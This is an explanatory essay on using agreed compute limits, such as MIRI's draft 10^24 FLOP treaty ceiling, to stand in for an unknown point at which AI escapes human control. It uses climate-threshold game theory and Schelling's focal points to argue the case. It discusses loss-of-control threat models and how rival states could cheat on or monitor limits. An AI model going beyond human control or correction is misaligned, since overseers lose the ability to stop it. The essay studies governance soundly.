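# Agreed lines in place of an unknown threshold of AI danger

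## What problem is an agreed line meant to solve?

An agreed line is a limit that several parties treat as their common stopping point, whether or not real danger begins there. Governments have drawn such lines for the size of warships, for public deficits and for global warming, often at a round number that nobody could have derived from the evidence alone. Some researchers now want one for artificial intelligence (AI), usually a cap on the computation a developer may use to make a single model.

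An agreed line is meant to guard against losing control of AI. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, and some of their leaders fear that nobody could correct such a system or switch it off. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a November 2026 post that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Many AI researchers are less worried. In a 2023 survey cited in the same paper, 38 percent of respondents from leading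 AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome once machines outperform people at every task, while the majority thought it less likely.

Two developers, or two states, that do share the fear still each gain from being ahead. The leading company wins customers and investors, and the leading state gains wealth and military power. Neither can tell which model, in a series of increasingly capable ones, would be the first that people could not control. Both would be glad if both stopped short of that model, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes much the same conflict, in which rogue machines are in no one's interest but AI brings real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Scher and colleagues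 estimate that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Two real rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, showed both the fear and the competition on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and decided to wait fourteen days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better successors. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but gave no figure for them. They also held that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally".

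The idea of a shared fear fits governments less well. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, so the idea that states share this fear is partly an assumption about the future.

### The danger point and the line

The *true threshold* is the unknown point in AI development beyond which humans could no longer control the systems. Its position depends on how the systems work, so negotiation cannot move it. The *agreed line* is the stopping point that the parties choose and write down. The two would coincide only by luck.

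MIRI's draft treaty illustrates the gap. Its signatories would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. In a training run, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well on a large body of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. With the chips running at that full speed, a developer would need about 5,300 of them for a week, or about a hundred for a year, to reach the proposed limit.

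MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. It describes adopting a threshold of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much compute is not enough to produce a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins.

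Many existing models are already above the line. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. MIRI does not consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense, and under the treaty people could keep using them. MIRI has therefore set the line well below the point where it suspects danger, out of caution and because better algorithms will make a run of the same size more productive.

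An agreed line would serve as a legal substitute for a test of danger. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector could apply that test to a model that does not exist yet. They therefore add a presumption that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. They think a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods would probably be harmless, but if it were unauthorised, the other signatories would still have to treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence.

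### Why count operations?

A line drawn at a dangerous ability would be closer to what people fear. Such a *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do, such as carrying out advanced AI research without human help. Testers try out a model to see where it stands relative to the line. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this kind of limit, but they settle for compute because a developer can know a training run's compute beforehand and the model's abilities only afterwards.

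The design of a model and the amount of training data determine how many operations training will take. Heim and Koessler point out that a company about to commit millions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips has its own reasons to estimate that number accurately. The firm that rents out the chips can also verify how much computing a customer used without looking at the model or its data.

Abilities cannot be predicted in advance in this way. Developers can use scaling laws, which are patterns in past results, to predict how well a model of a given size will score at guessing the next piece of a text. But MIRI notes that someone would still have to connect that score to abilities in the real world, and that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a score of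 this type, perplexity, as a common yardstick for the industry. Yet Mint's *Explained* quotes him as writing that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, even though he expects entirely new capabilities to emerge as it improves.

So testers can tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold only once the model exists. That is early enough for most products, but it could be too late for a system that might escape control because, as MIRI argues, people may be unable to contain a dangerous AI after it is built. The drafters compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake at once.

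Compute's weakness is that it is only loosely connected to harm. More compute tends to bring better prediction, better prediction tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

### Ceilings and reporting triggers

A limit on compute can be a *ceiling*, which nobody may cross, or a *reporting trigger*, which developers may cross, though doing so brings duties such as disclosure or testing.

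The draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a lower line at 10^22 FLOP, below which a developer needs no permission. Between the two lines, the developer must declare the run in advance, disclose the code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could also order a pause partway through the run. The lower line is therefore a very demanding reporting trigger, close to a licence requirement.

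The best-known compute lines in law have been much milder and have not forbidden anyone to train a larger model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

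Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should be used to trigger reporting. It would pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of ability would then decide what precautions a developer must take. Because compute is a crude measure, they think it should carry mild consequences, whereas the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses it to impose a ban. Part of the disagreement comes from the setting, since Heim and Koessler write for regulators with authority over companies, while the MIRI draft is for rival states with no authority above them. The deeper disagreement is over timing. Filtering first and testing afterwards makes sense if people can safely keep a finished model in the laboratory while they test it, and the MIRI group doubts that they always could.

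Setting the number wrong also does more harm with a ceiling than with a reporting trigger. A reporting trigger that is too low gives some companies needless paperwork, and one that is too high lets regulators overlook a model they should have examined. A ceiling that is too low makes the world give up useful AI for no benefit, and one that is too high lets developers legally build what the ban was meant to prevent.

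### Three jobs for a line

Rivals might want a line to keep everyone below the dangerous level. To do that, the line has to stay below the true threshold, and nobody could confirm that it does. Ten years without a disaster under a 10^24 ban would be consistent with a true threshold just above the line or one a thousand times higher. The rivals might learn that the line had failed only when it was too late to fix.

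They might also want a line so that each party knows what the others will do. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls a real competitive cost, and its leaders complain that they make such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A general promise would not help them much, because two governments could both sincerely renounce superintelligence and still disagree about whether the next model counts. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because they avoid disputes about the meaning of words. The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposes would leave more room for such disputes, and its leaders accept that interpreting them will require some judgement. Almost any clear number will let each side predict what the other will do, provided each expects the other to keep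 to it, which is why numbers that people converge on easily are appealing whatever their other merits.

Finally, an agreed line has to make breaches visible. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing to assume that Washington is hiding chips, and Washington to assume the same of Beijing, so a rule that either could break in secret would reassure neither. Limiting compute helps because large runs need a lot of hardware. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI estimates that a cheat who stayed at sixteen chips to avoid notice would need about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft's separate ban on research into more powerful algorithms is far harder to police, since inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Openness can also help competitors, and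 Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI gives them a clearer picture of where it stands by publishing its internal measurements.

These aims can conflict. A low line reduces the risk of crossing the true threshold, but a high line makes cheating easier to catch, because a hundred thousand chips working on a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than a thousand chips on a 10^24 run. MIRI gives caution priority and admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips.

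A line can work well between the parties and still leave them in danger. If the United States and China signed the treaty, inspectors visited every large data centre, and nobody exceeded 10^24 FLOP, each government would know what the other was doing and would soon hear of a violation. But a laboratory could still use approved methods to train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP that nobody could control, because the parties had misjudged where the danger begins. A line could also lie safely below the true threshold but collapse within months because neither side could tell whether the other was observing it. Even a misplaced line might have some value, since rivals used to checking each other could lower it together if they noticed the danger in time, but it might equally persuade them that they had nothing left to worry about.

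Whether an agreed line is worth having therefore depends on whether rivals settle on one when anyone can object that the number is arbitrary, whether they keep to it once they would gain by crossing it, and whether keeping to it makes them any safer. Each question needs separate evidence, most of which comes from older limits in other fields.

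## Why does an unknown danger point make restraint hard?

If two rivals knew which model would be the first to escape human control, neither would have much reason to build it, because its maker would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. When neither knows, each can expect that the next model will probably be safe, and that its maker will get most of the benefit while both share the added danger.

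Economists have studied this problem mainly for climate change. Scientists suspect that warming beyond some point would cause abrupt damage, such as the loss of the polar ice sheets, but they cannot say where that point lies. Two simple games help describe the difficulty. In a *prisoners' dilemma*, each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both lose if both defect, so the parties need some way to enforce a bargain. In a *coordination game*, several outcomes are stable and each party wants to do what it expects the others to do, so the parties mostly need to talk.

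The economist Scott Barrett (2013) argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a catastrophe at a known point turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and that uncertainty about the point usually turns it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

### Barrett's model

In the model, identical countries each choose how far to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Each unit a country cuts slows gradual warming, which is worth *b* to every country. A country that cuts *q* units pays *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the total cut falls short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss *X*.

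Barrett works through a case with 20 countries, *b* and *c* both equal to 1, and a threshold of 600 units of cuts. Under an equal split, each country cuts 30 units at a cost of 450. A country that considered only itself and gradual warming would cut one unit, at a cost of 0.5. Dropping from 30 units to one would save it 449.5 and lose it 29 in benefits from slower warming, a net gain of 420.5. But total cuts would then fall short of 600, and the catastrophe would follow. If the catastrophe costs each country more than 420.5, no country wants to drop out while the others do their share.

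The outcome in which every country cuts one unit and the catastrophe happens is also stable, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. All the countries prefer the safe outcome, so a treaty only has to help them coordinate on it. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". If the loss were smaller, between 50 and 420.5, the countries would still be better off collectively if they avoided the catastrophe, but each would gain by cutting less, so they would again face a prisoners' dilemma.

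If the threshold could lie anywhere from 450 to 750, with every value equally likely, each country would have to cut 37.5 units to be certain of safety. The last of those units costs the country 37.5, returns 1 in slower warming, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in 300. A country acting for itself would cut that unit only if the catastrophe cost it at least 36.5 × 300, or 10,950. If the countries acted together, a loss of 153 each would be reason enough.

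Barrett's table puts the figure for this case at 13,323. It also gives 8,703 for a threshold between 590 and 610, compared with 421 for a known one. That jump looks too large, since the same reasoning about the last unit, applied to the payoffs he states, gives about 590 for such a narrow range. Both 8,703 and 590 exceed 421, though, and the loss needed to hold countries in place grows roughly in proportion to the width of the uncertainty. A small lapse brings the whole loss when the threshold is known but adds only a little to the risk when it is unknown, so the temptation to free-ride returns. Barrett finds that uncertainty can make countries want to do more collectively while each of them does less.

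Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not make restraint harder in the model. Countries that judge a gamble by its average outcome replace the known loss with the expected one, and the threshold stays where it was. If the same holds for AI, knowing whether losing control would be terrible or fatal matters less for restraint than knowing when it would happen.

The number of parties also matters. In Barrett's model, a treaty can secure full restraint among two or three countries even without the threat of catastrophe, because if a country withdrew, the remaining members would relax their own restraint enough to hurt it. A race between two leading states resembles that case more than climate change does. But Barrett assumes, following the custom of international law, that countries obey a treaty for as long as they belong to it. Rivals who suspect each other of cheating are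 unlikely to accept that assumption.

### What players did in the laboratory

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, had groups of six students play a simplified version of the problem. Each player started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing it. Each player would keep €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target.

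Other groups faced a risk of only 50 or 10 percent, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 percent version. At those risks, members of a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €20 or €36 each, so they had little or no reason to pay.

Barrett blames the failures at 90 percent mostly on the ban on talking. The groups also seem to have had a sum in mind and narrowly missed it. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports a rerun of the game that didn't mention climate. More than 65 percent of groups succeeded, and the rest came very close.

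None of these groups had to guess where the threshold was. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of having to guess with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played once in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

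When the players knew that they needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each, eight of ten groups escaped the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten escaped. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the twenty groups escaped, whether or not the size of the loss was also uncertain. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that they had no chance of escaping.

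*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which added three narrower ranges to find out how much uncertainty a group can bear. The paper's model predicts that the game changes abruptly at a certain width. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W*. That exceeds €0.95 only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. A range of 145 to 155 should therefore leave the players in a coordination game, and a range of 140 to 160 should put them in a prisoners' dilemma.

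| Where the threshold could lie | Average target proposed for the group | Average pledges, added up for ten players | Average chips bought by the group | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to escape the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
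| 135 to 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The break comes where the model puts it, but behaviour is less extreme than the model predicts. Players in the wide ranges still bought chips, mostly the cheap ones, when in theory they would buy none. The groups facing a range of 145 to 155 also had a practical handicap, since ten people cannot split 155 whole chips equally. Six of these groups bought too few chips to be certain of escaping, but they still had a 30 to 80 percent chance.

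### What became of the targets and pledges

The players' announcements are the closest equivalent to an agreed line in these experiments. With a known threshold, 83 percent of players proposed exactly 150 chips, and nearly everyone delivered what they had pledged. As the range of possible thresholds widened, players announced slightly more but bought far fewer chips. With a range of 100 to 200, the average player proposed a target of 166 and the pledges came to 158, but the groups bought 77.

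In questionnaires after the game, players facing a known threshold or a very narrow range said they mostly used pledges to show their intentions. Those facing a wide range said they used proposals and pledges to get others to pay. Some avoided proposing 200, the only safe number, because they thought a lower figure would be more credible. Everyone could see the number proposed, but that did little to stop players from paying less when they gained by doing so.

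The experiment was a harsh test of an agreed line, though, because the groups never settled on a single target and played only once, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) removed both limitations in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants played the ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 percent of whatever they had left if the group failed. Before rounds one and six, each player proposed a total, and the average became the group's agreed target. After every round, players could compare everyone's payments with that target and with what each person had pledged.

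When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent paid in at least $120. The 30 percent figure overstates the failure, because the best choice for a group facing that range was to pay about $107 and accept the remaining risk. These groups paid $101 on average, far more than the $11 expected if each player acted only out of self-interest, although their payments fell over the rounds. Repeated rounds, visible payments and an agreed target may each have helped, but every group had all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

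Some groups learned halfway through that the range had shrunk. When it shrank to between $84 and $156, 40 percent of groups paid at least $120, hardly more than without this information. When it shrank to between $108 and $132, 70 percent did, though with ten groups in each condition the improvement could be chance. Only 20 percent of the groups with this narrower range paid at least $132, which would have guaranteed safety at $22 per player.

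Knowing more about the odds of where the threshold lies may not help if the range of possible values stays as wide. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) asked 1,500 people in Spain to contribute to a fund that needed either €5 or €10. Some participants knew that the two amounts were equally likely, and others knew only that it was one or the other. Both groups gave the same on average. Since the amount was uncertain for everyone, the study doesn't show how much people would have given if they had known the threshold.

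Players in all these games succeeded by paying enough between them, so one player's generosity could make up for another's meanness. In a race towards more capable AI, a single developer that goes too far can cause the disaster alone, however careful its rivals are. The games therefore resemble the AI race most closely in how each participant privately decides whether a small extra risk is worth taking.

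### A race in numbers

Take two rivals, A and B, each deciding whether to take another step forward, such as training a more capable model. A step gives the side that takes it 3 and costs the other side 2, through lost customers or lost security. Each step also carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that costs each side 20, an expected cost of 2 per step to both. The payoffs for one round, A's first, are:

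| | B holds | B steps |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| A steps | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds, A gets +1 by stepping and 0 by holding. If B steps, A gets −3 by stepping and −4 by holding. A therefore does better by stepping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which both step and end up at −3, though both would have preferred the 0 they get if both hold.

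If both sides knew for certain that the next step would bring disaster, stepping alone would yield 3 − 20, or −17, so neither would step if it expected the other to hold. Disaster would still be possible, because a side that was sure its rival would step would do better to step too. Only one disaster would occur either way, leaving that side with −19 if it stepped and −22 if it held. Each side's best choice would therefore be to match the other, which makes this a coordination game, and a simple exchange of assurances to hold could settle it.

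Suppose the two sides still don't know where the danger lies, but announce a line that forbids either from taking the next step. The announcement changes none of the numbers in the table. A side that crosses the line alone still gains 3 and runs a one-in-ten risk, for a net payoff of +1. Barrett jokingly suggested that countries could solve their problem by building a Doomsday Machine that was certain to set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level. An agreed line also specifies a level, but crossing it does not make catastrophe certain.

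Something else has to deter crossing. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for each forbidden step would be enough here, because stepping is worth exactly 1 more than holding, whatever the rival does. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that made joining worthwhile by restricting trade with outsiders. Where no authority can impose a penalty, the rivals can only punish each other, which requires them to meet again.

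### When repetition holds a line in place

Suppose the two sides play this game repeatedly, and each promises to hold until the other steps and to race from then on. Each side's *discount factor* is the weight it gives today to a payoff one round away. With a discount factor of 1/4, a side values a gain in the next round a quarter as much as the same gain now. A government worried about the next election has a low discount factor, and so does a company that doubts it will survive the year.

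A side that breaks the promise gets +1 once and −3 in every round after that. With a discount factor *d*, the later losses weigh 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today, so holding pays if

1 ≤ 3*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* ≥ 1/4.

That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that the rival notices a breach at once. If a breach goes unnoticed for three rounds, the cheat gains 1 in each of them before the race begins, and the condition becomes *d*³ ≥ 1/4, or *d* ≥ 0.63. If the rival notices at once but a lone step yields 10 instead of 1, *d* has to be at least 10/13, or about 0.77. With both problems together, *d* has to be at least about 0.92. In general, if a lone step yields *G*, each side loses *L* per round in a race, and a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, holding is at least as good as cheating when *d*ᵏ ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

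Restraint therefore depends on quick detection, a limited gain from a breach, and patience, and AI rivals may or may not meet these conditions.

People do seem to play in this conditional way. In some of the games that Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran, players did not know which round would be the last. In the groups that succeeded in these games, members tended to give more after the others had given more. Players who knew the game would end after ten rounds did not show this pattern.

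The threat also has to be believable. In one sense it is, because once one side races, the other does best to race as well. But both would then lose 3 a round, and both would gain by forgiving the breach and going back to holding. A side that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. For this reason, Barrett thinks enforcement in treaties of this kind is generally weak, even when countries meet repeatedly, as long as they can renegotiate after a breach.

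The example makes two simplifications that affect the numbers. First, it keeps the risk of each step constant, whereas each safe step would reveal something about a fixed but unknown threshold. If the threshold were equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps, the risk would rise from 1/10 to 1/9, then 1/8, and the fifth step would be the first not worth taking alone. By then the rivals would already have run a 40 percent chance of disaster. Second, the example lets the game continue after a disaster, while a real loss of control might end it. In that case the required discount factor rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, because a rival whose cheating causes the disaster never faces the race meant to punish it.

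When the conditions hold, many different bargains are stable. The rivals could stop now, stop after five more steps, or take turns. Racing forever also remains stable, because neither side gains by stopping alone. Even if both sides would honour a stopping point, they have to settle on the same one, and they can use an agreed line to do so. But if a breach would stay hidden too long or gain the violator too much, no line will hold, wherever it is set, because a line can only select among outcomes that the rivals' own interests already sustain.

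## What makes a line one that rivals will converge on?

If one rival thinks the agreed limit is 10^24 FLOP and the other thinks it is 10^25, the second can train a model that the first considers a breach, and a race may begin even though both meant to stop.

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to understand how Cold War enemies might keep a war limited when they could hardly talk to each other. He argued that they look for a *focal point*, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to notice and choose it. Most later research on how people settle on one option out of many starts from his work.

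### Guessing what the other will guess

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on what he predicts about her, and so on without end. They will probably still find each other if some place in the store is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

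Schelling tried puzzles like this on friends and students, an admittedly unscientific sample. Respondents could not communicate and won only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 of 42 said heads |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left corner |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made equal piles |
| Choose a place and a time to meet in New York | A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon |
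| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |

None of these answers is correct in itself. People ticking squares at random would pick the top left corner about one time in sixteen, but well over half of Schelling's respondents chose it. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated and extended his informal results since Mehta, Starmer and Sugden took them up in 1994.

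To work in this way, an option has to be conspicuous and the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had parachuted into the same area. On a map with one house and many crossroads, all eleven people who chose the house met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. When he drew a single crossroads and many houses, most people chose the crossroads.

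Rivals in AI can talk, unlike the couple in the store, but Schelling thought that focal points matter in open negotiation too. Negotiators usually face a range of outcomes that both would prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, each could hold out for a little more, and each knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal. A negotiator therefore needs a stopping point that the other side will believe is final. If he has been demanding 60 percent and comes down to 50, he can hold firm there, but if he comes down to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding. He has an argument for 50 that he lacks for 49, which Schelling put as "If not here, where?"

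Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crudely simple. When governments discussed how to fund UNRRA, an Allied relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 percent of each country's national product. He admitted that the United States had wanted that figure from the start. Real bargains like this one are weak evidence, because power or a sense of fairness could have produced the same result. The puzzles are stronger evidence, because the players could rely only on what each expected of the other.

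### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Schelling argued that limits in war settle most easily on differences of kind. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on each other, though they had it. They could have allowed it only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer or more sensible. But each would have left both sides guessing how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" was unambiguous. Schelling adds, in a passage of *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, that the restraint was voluntary and that only the threat of gas in return could enforce it.

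He found the same pattern in Korea, where a river marked the northern border and neither side used nuclear weapons. The United States never bombed air bases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips before bombing American targets, which kept up the pretence that the raids had started in Korea.

A limit on quantity is harder to defend than a limit of zero, because if ten are acceptable, eleven can hardly be much worse, and whoever concedes eleven will have the same trouble with twelve. Schelling illustrated this with an exercise in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in any detail they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a maximum size, a list of permitted targets or a number of miles from a city would match few others or none, and that the winners would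 choose something simple, such as no use at all. He claimed only that some limits are much easier than others to arrive at without negotiating, not that the exercise proved which limits would last in a war.

On his account, each side keeps to such a limit for fear of losing it, because a side that breaks it cannot count on both sides finding another. Similarly, in the repeated race in the previous section, each side held because a breach would start a race. That threat works only if both sides can recognise a breach, which is easier when the rule is "none" than when it is "not too many".

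### Eighty years of small bombs that nobody dropped

The nuclear limit is a useful case because nothing physical marks it. Schelling (2005) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that by the end of the Eisenhower administration a nuclear weapon could have less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Anyone who judged weapons by the damage they do had no reason to treat small nuclear weapons as special.

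Some US leaders wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the country should break down the "false distinction" between the two. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Neither man got his way, and Eisenhower left office without having used one. By 1964 President Johnson was insisting that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and he reminded the public that no nation had used the bomb in nineteen years. Schelling was struck by that number. A leader who broke the tradition would have thrown away what the earlier restraint had built up, and that loss grew every year.

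People who wanted to keep the limit fought hardest over exceptions that looked harmless. The neutron bomb was designed as a small weapon that would kill by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Its critics feared that governments would be tempted to use it because it was mild, and the Carter administration did not put it into production. In the 1970s American arms controllers and energy analysts also rejected, apparently without argument, a plan to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. The bombs would have hurt nobody, but they would have accustomed people to nuclear explosions, and people would then have had to argue about which ones were acceptable.

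Schelling accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union held back against each other mainly because each feared retaliation. He found stronger evidence for the line's influence in wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union fought and lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them, and Britain did not use them against Argentina. He was also impressed that Soviet officials in the 1960s denied a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a nuclear war.

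Even in these wars, leaders may have had other reasons to hold back. Schelling thought there were more than enough such reasons in Korea, and he could not recall American officials worrying much about setting a precedent. No one can say whether the tradition would have recovered from a breach. He thought the horror might have returned with greater force, or governments might have come to see nuclear weapons as effective tools of war. So the case shows that a distinction with little physical basis can shape the behaviour of hostile states for decades, but not how much temptation that distinction could have withstood.

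### Giving way a little at a time

Schelling (1966) wrote in *Arms and Influence* that children invented the standard way to get around a line, which is to cross it a little at a time. A child who is told not to go into the water puts his feet in and says he is not "in" the water. If the parent accepts this, the next dispute is about his knees, and before long the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

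The blogger Scott Alexander turned this into an argument for defending arbitrary points in his 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. He imagined someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might well accept, since he would still be almost wholly opposed to murder and could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill would make him slightly more willing to take the next, and he may go on accepting until he is a killer. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to swear beforehand to stop at, say, five pills, and to give his most precious possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

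Four or six pills would have served about as well as five, and Gandhi will be able to say so when somebody offers him the sixth. But he will be able to say the same about the seventh, with less will to resist it. The argument for holding an arbitrary point is therefore that every later point is just as arbitrary. This argument doesn't help anyone choose five in the first place. Holding the line also depends on the friend, since an oath that nobody enforced would leave the later Gandhi free to reconsider.

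Something similar could happen with a compute ceiling. Companies and governments that had come to rely on larger models after one increase would probably find the next increase easier to accept.

### Players who want different lines

The people in the department store didn't care where they met, as long as they did, but rivals usually care which point they converge on. Schelling tested this with a version of heads or tails in which player A won $3 and player B $2 if both said heads, with the prizes reversed if both said tails. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's said heads, which Schelling observed was substantially better than chance. An A and a B drawn at random from those groups would have matched about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people tossing coins. That was still much worse than the roughly 76 percent in the version with equal prizes, where the players had no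 conflict.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a far smaller difference in payoffs was enough to disrupt coordination. They asked people to imagine that they and a stranger were each choosing between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and a less famous skyscraper, and would both win money if they chose the same one. When the prizes were equal, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them would have matched 82 percent of the time. When one player would get $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got more, only 60 percent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If both kinds of player chose it about equally often, a pair would have matched about 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from flipping coins.

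When the prizes are equal, only the tower's fame distinguishes the options. The extra dollar gives each player a different favourite. Each then has to wonder whether the other will hold out for the dollar or give it up, and whether the other expects him to give it up.

The money in that game was imaginary, but larger stakes don't seem to make players overlook a difference in payoffs. When Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the prizes, players who would earn different amounts matched about as often as theory predicts for people who choose at random, whatever the stakes. Larger stakes brought more coordination on the conspicuous option only when both players would earn the same.

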